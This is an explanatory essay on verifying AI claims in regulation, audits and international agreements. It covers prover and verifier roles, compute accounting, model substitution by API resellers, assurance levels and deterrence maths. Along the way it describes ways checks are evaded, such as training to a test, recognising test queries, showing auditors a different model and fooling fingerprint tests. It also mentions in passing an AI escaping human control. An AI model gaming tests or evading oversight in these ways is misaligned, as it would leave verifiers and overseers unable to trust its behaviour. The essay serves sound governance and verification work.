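# Verifying Claims About AI in Domestic Regulation and in International Agreements

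## What verifying a claim about AI involves

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, verification is any process that gives one party justified confidence that another party's claim about its AI is true, or that the other party is following a rule. The claim may be a company's assurance to a buyer, a legally required filing, or one government's promise to another. The party making the claim generally knows far more about the system than the party relying on it, and may gain from misstating the facts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief on the most capable general-purpose systems, adds that the check should not weaken a system's security or reveal proprietary information.

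An AI model is in practice a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. To train a model, the developer runs vast amounts of data through it and adjusts the weights, often for months, until the outputs improve. Deployment means putting the finished system into use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term with reference to users in real-world settings, though a company can also deploy a model to its own staff alone. Compute means computational resources, which engineers measure in operations (single arithmetic steps) or in chips and time. Thirty thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need a little over three months to perform 10^26 operations.

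Suppose a developer makes two claims. The test claim is that, before release, its deployed model passed an agreed test of whether it helps with biological weapons. The no-other-run claim is that the developer did no other training run above 10^26 operations. A corporate customer considering buying access to the model, the national regulator, and a rival state all want to check both claims.

### Claims, evidence and the two parties

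In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the party whose claim is in question the prover and the party that checks it the verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. In the example, the developer is the prover and the customer or the regulator is the verifier. Under an agreement between states, the developer's own government would probably be the prover, since it would have promised to hold its companies to the rule, and the verifier might be the rival government or an international body. The term "prover" does not imply honesty, and Baker and colleagues expect some provers to try to fake proof of their compliance.

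A claim is worth checking only if it could turn out to be false. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely to be true. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, instead seeks mathematical proof. Their examples of developers' public claims range from promises an outsider could test, such as following a stated protocol for using data, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which nobody could test as stated. They also concede that some important claims cannot be verified.

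The same paper draws on a framework that safety engineers use in aviation, nuclear power and defence, which separates the claim, the evidence, and the argument that links them. A log of the model's answers to the weapons questions is evidence for the test claim, but the argument also depends on the log being genuine and on the tested model having the same weights as the one customers now use. Each of these is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence, and if the developer offers none, it is an assumption.

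Disclosure alone does not verify a claim. When a developer publishes a figure for its training compute, that does not help a reader who doubts the figure to check it. The EU, the US and China have rules that require developers to document and report on their systems, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for anything that measures or characterises a system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Running the weapons test on the model is evaluation, while verification establishes that it was the agreed test, that the model was the one on sale and that the reported score is the real one. The paper proposes that an audit do both, because a company can make a claim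 so weak that confirming it would help nobody, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system". The auditor should therefore also measure the company against outside standards.

Developers make claims about chips, data, code, models, tests, staff and company procedures, and outsiders can verify some of these much more reliably than others. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and each can perform only a finite, known number of operations per second, which led Brundage and colleagues in 2020 to call hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle". Data, code and weights cost almost nothing to copy, so a verifier who sees one copy learns little about whether others exist. Outsiders can test a model's behaviour, but mostly not its inner workings. According to the UN board, current techniques cannot reliably verify those to another party, and even developers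 struggle with many properties of their own models. Claims about staff and procedures, such as who signed off the release or whether the safety team could have stopped it, depend on less solid evidence. Brundage and colleagues' 2026 paper lists several kinds of evidence, including board minutes, approval emails, interviews and casual conversations with employees, as well as training records and logs of how the company allocated its compute.

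The rule determines how many of these a verifier has to cover. Baker and colleagues consider only rules on models, data and code, not matters such as a company's general cybersecurity or ownership. The 2026 auditing paper covers the whole organisation, on the grounds that a sound result for one component can mislead people about the risk from the rest.

### Declared and undeclared activity

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job in two. The verifier has to establish that declared activity, meaning the AI work the prover has reported, complies with the rule. It also has to establish that there is no undeclared activity on a scale that matters. Baker and colleagues divide each part in two again, because a prover can cheat on each in two ways.

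| What the verifier must establish | How the developer could break the rule |
|---|---|
| Declared work happened as described | It reports three months of answering customers' queries when the chips were training a second model |
| Declared work complies with the rule | It truthfully reports a model that failed the agreed test, and hopes nobody looks closely |
| Known data centres did no large undeclared work | It trains a second model in a reported data centre and leaves the run out of its reports |
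| No hidden data centres or scattered chips did such work | It trains the second model in a facility that it never reported |

If all four hold, every large use of compute complied. The scheme was designed to have that property, starting from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear material. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The scheme guarantees little below that scale. A prover might also stay under the threshold in two categories at once and combine the pieces, so the suggested remedy is to set the threshold for each category lower than the one for the whole.

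The division also shows where a set of checks is weakest. A prover who wants to cheat will pick the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the lowest of the four chances, not their average. If the verifier would catch a breach 95% of the time on the first two rows, 90% on the third and 30% on the fourth, the overall chance is about 30%. This is a rule of thumb, because the expense of building a secret data centre, for example, might push a cheat towards a cheaper route with a higher chance of detection.

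The test claim belongs to the first half because it concerns one model and one test, both of which the verifier can ask to see. Narrower claims let a verifier skip parts of the scheme, so a customer who cares only about this claim can ignore hidden data centres. The no-other-run claim belongs mostly to the second half, but verifying it also involves the first, because a developer could report the forbidden run under a false description, as in the top row of the table.

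Ruling out undeclared activity is harder because the claim covers everything the developer did, and a single hidden run would make it false. The developer's records cannot establish the claim, since a complete set and a set with one run missing may look the same. The verifier therefore has to search, and finding nothing is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to detect a hidden run. Let *q* be the verifier's prior estimate of the chance that a hidden run exists, and *d* the chance that the search would detect one if one exists. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance of a hidden run is *q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *qd*). If *q* is 20%, a search that detects nine in ten hidden runs lowers the chance to about 2%, while one that detects three in ten lowers it only to about 15%.

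Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on how to verify that a country's declaration is complete. In 1991 they learned that Iraq had built an undeclared nuclear programme while under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of checks on civilian nuclear material. An IAEA account contrasts two later cases. South Africa cooperated through a long and difficult process, which ended successfully. North Korea cooperated at first, then much less as problems surfaced, and the agency could not determine whether the country's initial report was complete. According to the account, assurance of completeness comes from the agency's own ability to detect undeclared material and activities.

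According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol that year. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of these states. For another 61, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. This suggests that ruling out undeclared material takes much more work than checking what states declare, even with a standing inspectorate and legal rights of access.

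The same difficulty arises with companies. Brundage and colleagues call it the completeness problem in their 2026 auditing paper. They grade confidence in an audit by assurance levels, and treat this problem as the core challenge at the higher levels. Verifiers do have one advantage with AI, because chips can do only so much work. A verifier who knows where the chips are can compare their capacity with the work their owner has declared, a method known as compute accounting.

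### Auditing and arms control

Verifying claims about AI draws on two older practices. In the first, outsiders check companies and their products. Financial auditors read accounts that the public never sees and publish an opinion on them. Food safety relies on repeated tests by different parties. In the dairy trade, according to the 2026 auditing paper, farmers and cooperatives test raw milk, processors test it again on arrival, and government regulators sample at random along the supply chain. These checks normally take place under a state that can punish a company for lying.

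In arms control, no such state stands above the parties. Brundage and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, describe arms control as a special case of regulation in which countries regulate themselves and rely mainly on reciprocity, since a state that breaks the agreement can expect others to follow. This makes verification more important. Harack, Trager and colleagues say in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell if the others are complying. Regulation and arms control already overlap in the routine inspection of chemical factories. Brundage notes in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay from before the 2024 US election, that these inspections give assurance that nobody is making chemical weapons there while protecting the owners' intellectual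 property.

The 2020 paper is an early attempt to apply both to AI. It grew out of a workshop in April 2019, and its ten recommendations include a task force on third-party auditing, better security features in AI chips, and a trial in which a laboratory would measure in great detail the compute used for a single project. Most of the paper concerns companies. In an appendix on arms control, the authors acknowledge that they do not know what hardware-based verification between states would look like. By 2025, Baker and colleagues had outlined six separate ways to do it, three technical and three relying on people such as whistleblowers, but they warned that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

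### When a verified rule misses its purpose

A verifier can establish that a prover kept a rule, but Baker and colleagues say plainly that their methods do not establish whether the rule was a good one. A limit on operations is only a rough proxy for a limit on dangerous capability. Because algorithms keep getting more efficient, a developer may in time use fewer than 10^26 operations to train a model more dangerous than one that exceeds the limit today. The no-other-run claim would then be true and thoroughly verified, but it would give the regulator little assurance that the developer had not trained a dangerous model.

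The test claim has a similar problem. The agreed test may leave out the kind of help that a weapon-maker needs, or the developer may learn the questions in advance and train the model to pass them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares the second case to teaching to the test, because the results satisfy the letter of the rule but defeat its intent. Volkswagen's diesel engines similarly ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test and much less cleanly on the road. Brundage cites that scandal as a sign of how hard verification can be even for a technology much narrower than AI. Keeping the questions secret would help against a developer who trains to the test, but it would not fix a test that covers the wrong things.

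Baker and colleagues recommend rules that target harmful development and deployment as narrowly as possible. Where rules can't be that precise, they suggest cautious thresholds and periodic review. Someone other than the verifier therefore has to keep checking whether 10^26 is still the right threshold.

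## What customers, regulators and rival states want from verification

The corporate customer, the national regulator and the rival state could all ask the developer for proof that its model passed the weapons test. The customer would use it to decide whether to buy, the regulator whether to allow the release, and the rival state whether to keep limiting its own AI. In their 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues distinguish audits that inform a private decision from audits that let parties make credible commitments when they have little trust or few means of enforcement. They warn that a single standard for both would either be too weak for the commitments or needlessly burden ordinary purchases. The right standard depends largely on what the party making the claim would gain by cheating and how well it could hide it.

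### Customers, investors and insurers

Customers usually access a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send queries and receive answers. They see only the answers, while the seller controls the machines that produce them. Smaller models cost less to run, so a seller can advertise an expensive model, answer with a cheaper one and keep the difference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways to do this. The seller can run a compressed version of the advertised model, randomly mix answers from the advertised model with answers from a substitute, or recognise test queries and treat them differently.

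Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for this kind of cheating among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints (each one model as sold by one reseller) from three of the services, using a fingerprint test that sends chosen prompts and compares the replies with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

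Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is probabilistic, so it supports a suspicion of substitution without proving which model answered or whether the seller meant to deceive. They do not extend the finding to the other 14 services. Because they used the official APIs as their baseline, their method would not catch a developer that quietly swapped its own model. Sellers might also evade detection. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to fool fingerprint tests, and notes that a seller may replace only a fraction of the answers, which a customer who sends a handful of test queries could easily miss.

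A customer who catches the seller cheating can sue for breach of contract or stop buying. Suing requires an identifiable defendant, and according to Zhang and colleagues, individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one service had a valid company registration, and four had shut down by the time of writing. A large developer is identifiable and has assets and a reputation to lose, so its customers are in a much stronger position.

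Customers also want to know that the seller is not keeping their data. They cannot check this by querying the model, because a seller who copies every prompt can return the same answers as one who deletes them. Harack suggests confidential computing, a set of chip features that keep data hidden during processing and can report which code ran. He thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, though he would not assume it could protect state secrets from a determined great power.

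The developer's safety statements are even harder for a customer to check, and this also hurts careful developers. A careless developer can publish the same assurances as one that pays for testing and security, while spending much less. If buyers can't tell the two apart, they have no reason to pay the careful developer more, a problem economists call adverse selection. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to reduce it. A single audit could serve thousands of buyers who lack the expertise to check for themselves. A buyer who relied on a recognised audit would also have some evidence of reasonable care if the model later caused harm.

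Insurers find AI risks hard to price because they are new and potentially catastrophic, and some insurers exclude them from cover. Audits would give insurers data to set prices, and they could then offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Investors have a reason to care even about AI companies in which they hold no shares, because a disaster at one developer could damage others that had no part in it, much as the Three Mile Island accident set back the whole nuclear industry.

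None of these parties can force a developer to open its records beyond what it has agreed to, so they can only refuse the deal. A large bank might negotiate a right to audit into its contract, but a monthly subscriber has no such bargaining power and has to rely on checks that others have demanded.

### Regulators

A regulator acts for people who have no contract with the developer. A customer might be satisfied with a model that would also help a stranger make a biological weapon, and the stranger's potential victims cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy the model. The regulator therefore has to decide whether the developer may release the model, must change it first, or should pay a penalty for the developer's past conduct.

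A developer that overstates its safety work could release earlier and take customers from its rivals. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest in which a company judges whether its own system is safe enough while competing to release it. Managers may press the safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. Much of this is not fraud. People who work closely together can talk themselves out of their doubts, so an outside check is useful even when everyone in the company is sincere. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test models before release, found safety problems that developers then fixed.

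A developer that set out to deceive could keep a dangerous model for internal use, or could show auditors a different model from the one it deploys, a possibility that Brundage raises in his essay on credible signals. But it would have to keep the secret inside a state that can search its offices, seize its records, fine it and make its staff testify. Its cloud provider and chip supplier may well be subject to the same courts.

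A developer's greatest worry is probably its own staff. Brundage proposes paying people who report false claims about AI, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for reports of financial wrongdoing. If the scheme worked, the authorities would pay few rewards, because companies would expect to be exposed and would not cheat. Baker and colleagues cite reports that AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers, and a company can dismiss or sue an employee who talks, though it cannot imprison them.

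A regulator with legal powers still needs to know what to ask for. According to Brundage and colleagues, most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with the industry. They favour private auditors, with the government setting the standards and punishing negligent or misleading audits. A regulator can also fail by deferring to companies. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning of what can happen when a manufacturer certifies too much of its own work and commercial pressure overrides safety.

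### Rival states

When the prover is a government, it holds most of the tools a domestic regulator would use. It commands the police and the courts, decides who may enter its territory, and can order its companies to keep quiet. An engineer who reports a secret training run to a foreign inspectorate may be charged with treason.

The prover may also control part of the hardware supply. Some proposed checks rely on security features inside AI chips, and a verifier cannot simply trust those features if a company the prover controls designed or made the chips. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for such schemes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) plan for governments playing a major role in AI projects and well-resourced states trying to subvert the checks. They expect many of the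 same methods to work on companies at home, but they call for separate analysis of domestic rules and less capable adversaries. Regulators may therefore be able to use much less demanding checks on companies than would work against a state.

A state that cheats could gain a military or economic lead that the other side, still limiting itself, discovers too late. The verifier has little legal power to prevent this, because a government can refuse an inspection or leave the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could define refusal itself as a violation, and that others could presume a refusing state to be cheating. That presumption will sometimes be wrong, because a government can have other things to hide. Harack and colleagues recount that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that they would expose his security apparatus to foreign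 powers, who might use the information to attack his regime.

Harack and colleagues give verification three purposes in an international AI agreement. It detects violations so that others can respond, deters violations by making detection likely, and gives a compliant state a regular, official way to show that it is complying. The last purpose matters because a compliant state also loses if its rival wrongly suspects it of a violation and starts to race.

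Under many international agreements on AI, each state would be both prover and verifier, since neither would limit its own AI unless the other did the same. A developer under domestic regulation never inspects its regulator's computers, but a government that demands access to a rival's data centres must expect to open its own to the rival's inspectors. Each side's negotiators therefore have conflicting aims, because they want checks strong enough to catch the other side's violations but light enough to accept at home.

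### The covert adversary

Harack and colleagues assume states will try to demonstrate compliance while also looking for ways around the checks. They call such a party a "covert adversary", a term from a 2007 cryptography paper by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. A covert adversary follows the verification procedure only where it would be caught breaking it.

A covert adversary is a prover that may cheat but can be deterred by the risk of exposure. It falls between an honest prover, whose mistakes are all the verifier would have to find, and one so determined to cheat that no check could deter it. The verifier doesn't need to make cheating impossible, as long as the risk of exposure outweighs what the prover could gain. The checks do have to withstand deliberate attack by people who have studied them.

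Deterrence depends on the prover's own estimate of the risk of being caught. A secret satellite might detect a hidden data centre, but it cannot deter a government that doesn't know the satellite exists.

The assumption fits companies as well as states, but the stakes differ. A reseller that nobody can identify risks little more than losing a customer, so even a fairly high chance of detection may not deter it. A large developer risks fines, lawsuits and losing staff. For a government, the main penalty may be the other side's response, and the case for verification between states starts with that response.

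### How detection could make an agreement possible

Suppose states A and B are considering an agreement to ban training runs above 10^26 operations. Each can either restrain itself or race. The payoffs in the table are invented, and A's are listed first.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer joint restraint, worth 3 to each, to a joint race, worth 1. But if B restrains itself, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

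The 0 for restraint by one side alone reflects Baker and colleagues' point about some AI risks. If an insecurely developed system could help terrorists obtain weapons, or escape human control and do damage worldwide, a state that took precautions alone would weaken its own industry and still be exposed to the other state's systems.

Now suppose that each state has some chance, *d*, of detecting a forbidden run early enough to resume racing before the cheater gains a lead. A cheater detected in time gets 1 instead of 4. The average payoff from cheating on a state that keeps its word is then 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. Restraint is worth 3, so cheating is worse than restraint once *d* is above one third. An agreement that neither state would have signed without verification can then benefit both. Both may still race, because racing remains the best reply for a state that expects the other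 to race.

The result depends heavily on the stakes. If a secret lead were worth 12 instead of 4, the chance of timely detection would have to exceed 82%. A government that expects to win an open race, and values winning more than joint restraint, is not in a prisoner's dilemma, and even perfect verification would give it no reason to sign.

Harack and colleagues use a version of the argument in which the parties meet repeatedly and a cheat can expect punishment in later rounds. Frequent interaction and quick detection make cooperation easier to sustain, even for impatient governments. They stress that verification also needs enforcement. In the calculation above, the cheat loses only because the other side responds; a state that detected the forbidden run but did not change its behavior would still get 0. Harack and colleagues compare war with cyber attacks. Wars between states are rare,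 and a state that invades another can hardly hide its identity and can expect a damaging response. Cyber attacks are very common, and the threat of punishment is weaker because the attackers are often hard to identify.

*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by Tom Milton, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who would like a slightly slower pace but says it would take coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic says his company cannot slow down because geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development.

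Milton runs a company that develops verification technology, as he openly says, and executives have an interest in blaming the race on somebody else. The statements are decent evidence that some people in the race would prefer a joint slowdown, but much weaker evidence about the governments that would have to sign an agreement, which may value the outcomes differently.

### Agreements without verification

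One objection to all this is that states have sometimes signed arms agreements without a verification system. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, and governments in the early twentieth century limited their navies without arranging inspections.

In reply, Harack and colleagues look at why governments accepted these terms. Everybody thought hiding a naval build-up was infeasible, so each state could watch the others without their help. The great powers doubted that a secret violation involving biological weapons would seriously threaten them. They thought the weapons had limited military value, and President Nixon reportedly remarked that the US could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons worried governments more, and they spent decades solving the problem of verification before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

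If governments saw advanced AI as a source of decisive power, an agreement on it would probably include inspections, as in the chemical case. The work inside a data centre is much easier to hide than a battleship, and no state has an obvious substitute for a lead in AI. Inspections matter less for modest agreements. Two governments might well promise to share research on AI risks without any inspections, since a broken promise would do them little harm.

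A second objection is that some states will cheat even when they expect to be caught. They may doubt that anybody will punish them, or think the gain is worth the punishment. Verification does not deter such a state, but it still protects the other side. In the table, a state that learns of the violation in time can start racing again and get 1, instead of continuing to comply alone and getting 0. This limits the damage from signing with a partner that cheats, and may make a cautious government more willing to sign.

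Harack and colleagues concede that, on a pessimistic reading of history, governments have never significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. Nuclear arms control limited the superpowers' arsenals only somewhat. Good verification may be necessary for an ambitious AI agreement, but this record gives little reason to think it would be enough.

### Cases that mix the settings

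Export controls are domestic law aimed at users abroad. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the US controls exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. The exporter is an ordinary domestic prover, because the US authorities can demand its sales records and prosecute it for false ones. They have no such power over the eventual user, whose government may be willing to help it hide the chips. Brundage wrote in 2024 that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which should be tracking illicit use of chips overseas, had so little money that journalists were filling some of the gaps.

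Baker and colleagues suggest verifying how foreign buyers use their chips instead of banning sales to whole countries. US companies could sell more, and the government could still block the military uses that worry it. The verifier's power would resemble a customer's, except that the seller would set the terms, and a foreign buyer would have to accept the checks or go without the chips. A buyer with another supplier could refuse the checks, and Brundage noted that China was trying to build its own supply chain.

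Strong export controls and very tight security for model weights might make an international agreement unnecessary for a while. Scher and Thiergart point out that if these measures preserved the US lead, the US government could control the most advanced AI through domestic regulation alone. The provers would then be companies under US jurisdiction. Scher and Thiergart expect this approach to work only in the short term, and it would give other countries no assurance about what the US itself was doing.

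The roles change again when a developer works for its own state's military. The government would normally want to inspect the company, but now it has a reason to keep others out, and military secrecy may exclude even the domestic regulator. A rival state will want to know whether supposedly civilian data centres are doing military work. Harack hopes better technology will let a government prove they are not, and he compares the problem to the international control of civilian nuclear technology. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that they could later admit inspectors without exposing that equipment.

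Armed forces, however, may not want to reassure anyone. Brundage acknowledges that they might prefer to make a system look more threatening to deter an enemy, or might refuse to accept the limits on their freedom of action that convincing proof would require. Buyers and regulators do not normally deal with a prover who benefits from looking dangerous.

A regulator may also want its national champion to win. Baker and colleagues say that US lawmakers and the Chinese government both appeared to retreat from stricter rules on AI, each fearing it would fall behind the other. A regulator under that pressure has less reason to look hard for violations, especially one that would delay an important release, even though its legal powers and the company's ability to hide things are unchanged. A foreign government would therefore be unwise to accept the regulator's word that the company had complied.

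Baker and colleagues think verification abroad would ease this pressure, because a government could be strict at home without worrying that companies in a rival country were cutting corners. But a foreign government will not trust domestic checks until the regulator is strict, and the regulator may not dare to be strict until it can check what is happening abroad.

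## How much confidence each setting needs

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. In a review, which gives limited assurance, an accountant mainly questions the managers and looks for inconsistent figures, then typically reports that nothing suggested the accounts were wrong. In a full audit, which gives reasonable assurance, the auditor also tests the records against other evidence and states an opinion that the accounts are fair. A full audit costs more and still doesn't provide certainty. Brundage and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power also use reasonable assurance, and that the right level depends partly on the cost of the audit and how much harm a mistake would do.

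A customer choosing between two models might accept limited assurance that one of them passed the weapons test. A rival state would want much stronger assurance of the developer's claim that there were no other training runs if the state had given up its own large runs in return for that claim.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In their 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at each higher level see more, stay longer and take less on trust. The costs below are rough estimates, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 rest on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

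| Level | Length | Auditors can detect | Auditors can miss | Cost | Readiness, as expected in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
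| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring or chips; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

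At AAL-1 the auditors query several versions of the model, read a limited set of documents and take the company's statements largely at face value. In the paper's sample conclusion, the auditors found no evidence in three weeks of queries that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The conclusion is worded negatively, like that of an accountant's review, and some professions would not call such an exercise an audit. Our customer could still learn from it that the model gave no obvious help with biological weapons under standard tests. The finding would go out of date quickly, and the customer would learn little about the rest of the company.

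AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Together, these steps cover most of the test claim. The auditors assume that the parts they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Auditors at the two lower levels are therefore better at finding mistakes than at finding fraud.

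The no-other-run claim needs at least AAL-3, where the whole company is in scope and the auditors track its compute. One of the paper's sample conclusions is almost identical to the claim, stating that compute accounting confirms that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed threshold. The auditors assume that their monitoring works as intended and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party, who expects the company to exploit any opening, would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

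AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that sceptic. The auditors assume that a well-funded company is trying hard to cheat, and they attack their own verification tools to find weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues introduced the term "very high assurance", which has no settled meaning in auditing, to connect auditing with arms control, and they call the result "treaty-grade". They consider neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet, and recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Auditors' fees of a few million dollars a year are small for companies that spend billions on computing, so the lack of methods is probably a bigger obstacle.

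The levels rank audits by access, methods and assumptions, not by the chance of catching a violation. A regulator who reads "AAL-2" on a report can learn which kinds of cheating the auditors could have missed, but not how often such cheating would go undetected.

### Effective verification

Arms-control negotiators have used a verification standard based on the harm a violation could do. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's special adviser on arms control, explained it in a December 1987 speech defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. He said verification was effective if the US could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. The speech appears in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

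Nitze admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, could possibly have ruled that out, and the US did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same freedom on American territory. But he thought a few hidden missiles would be of little use, because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to operate them or maintain the bases they needed without the US noticing. According to a press report in the CIA's *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he told senators that without flight tests the Soviets would come to doubt whether the missiles worked.

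Two other supporters of the treaty made similar points. William Colby, a former CIA director, told the Senate that the Soviets could hide several weapons but not an effective military force, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. Secretary of State George Shultz acknowledged that no treaty could "fully guarantee compliance with its terms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact*. The treaty's critics saw many more opportunities for cheating.

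Nitze's argument applies fairly well to the no-other-run claim. A run above 10^26 operations takes thousands of chips and often several months, so the verifier has something large to look for and some time to find it. The argument fails for violations that are small but serious, because a verifier who tolerates small violations would miss them. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of disabling a safety feature and of carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. A thief can test a stolen model in private, on far fewer chips than it took to train, and the copy does not become less reliable with age.

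Like effective verification, AAL-4 requires auditors to detect serious violations before they can do significant harm. But AAL-4 auditors would also catch relatively small hidden runs, while Nitze was prepared to miss a few missiles. Two states that cared only about very large runs might therefore need less than AAL-4, despite its "treaty-grade" label.

### How the IAEA sets its goals

To apply Nitze's standard, a verifier has to decide how large a violation matters and how soon it must be detected. The IAEA sets figures for both. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make an explosive device. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they are not the minimum needed for a chain reaction.

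The deadline for detecting missing nuclear material depends on how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspectors therefore need to check a store of plutonium metal much more often than a pond of used fuel.

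The IAEA's inspection goal for a facility covers both quantity and timeliness. Inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity of nuclear material over a full accounting period, even a little at a time, and they must check often enough to notice a sudden removal. The agency can also set a target probability, such as for detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. Individual checks can have modest detection probabilities. The agency's safeguards glossary gives the example of a fresh fuel inspection with a 50% chance of detecting gross defects.

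The IAEA checks some countries more closely than others. Once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it can reduce its checks at some declared facilities. The glossary says that the IAEA cannot provide absolute assurance and that deterrence is "essentially non-quantifiable", though the agency expects better detection to increase deterrence.

An AI agreement could set similar goals. For the claim that there was no other run, the significant quantity would be 10^26 operations. Thirty thousand of the chips described earlier would take just over three months to perform them, so a verifier who checked monthly would have about two months to respond after the first check. With 300,000 chips, the run would take less than ten days and could begin and end between two checks. Baker and colleagues wrote that frontier development was already approaching hundreds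 of thousands of chips in early 2025. The 10^26 threshold has a weaker basis than the 8 kg of plutonium, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model.

### How likely detection has to be

The chance of detection needed to deter a cheat depends on the cheat's incentives. Suppose a prover gains *G* if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses *L* if the verifier catches it, both compared with keeping the rule. If the verifier catches it with probability *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. This is below zero, and honesty pays better, when

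*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 100 and *L* is 900, the chance of detection has to exceed 10%. If *L* is 25 instead, the chance has to exceed 80%. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ratio matters. The one-third threshold in the game between states A and B follows the same rule, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2.

Late detection raises the bar because it lowers *L*. A state that the verifier catches early in a forbidden run loses the agreement, and perhaps faces sanctions, without having a model to show for it. A state caught at the end already has the model. With *G* still at 100, and again with invented losses:

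| When the verifier finds out | *L* | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the run | 900 | Above 10% |
| Halfway through | 300 | Above 25% |
| Shortly before the end | 25 | Above 80% |
| After the cheat has secured a lasting lead | 0 or less | No chance is high enough |

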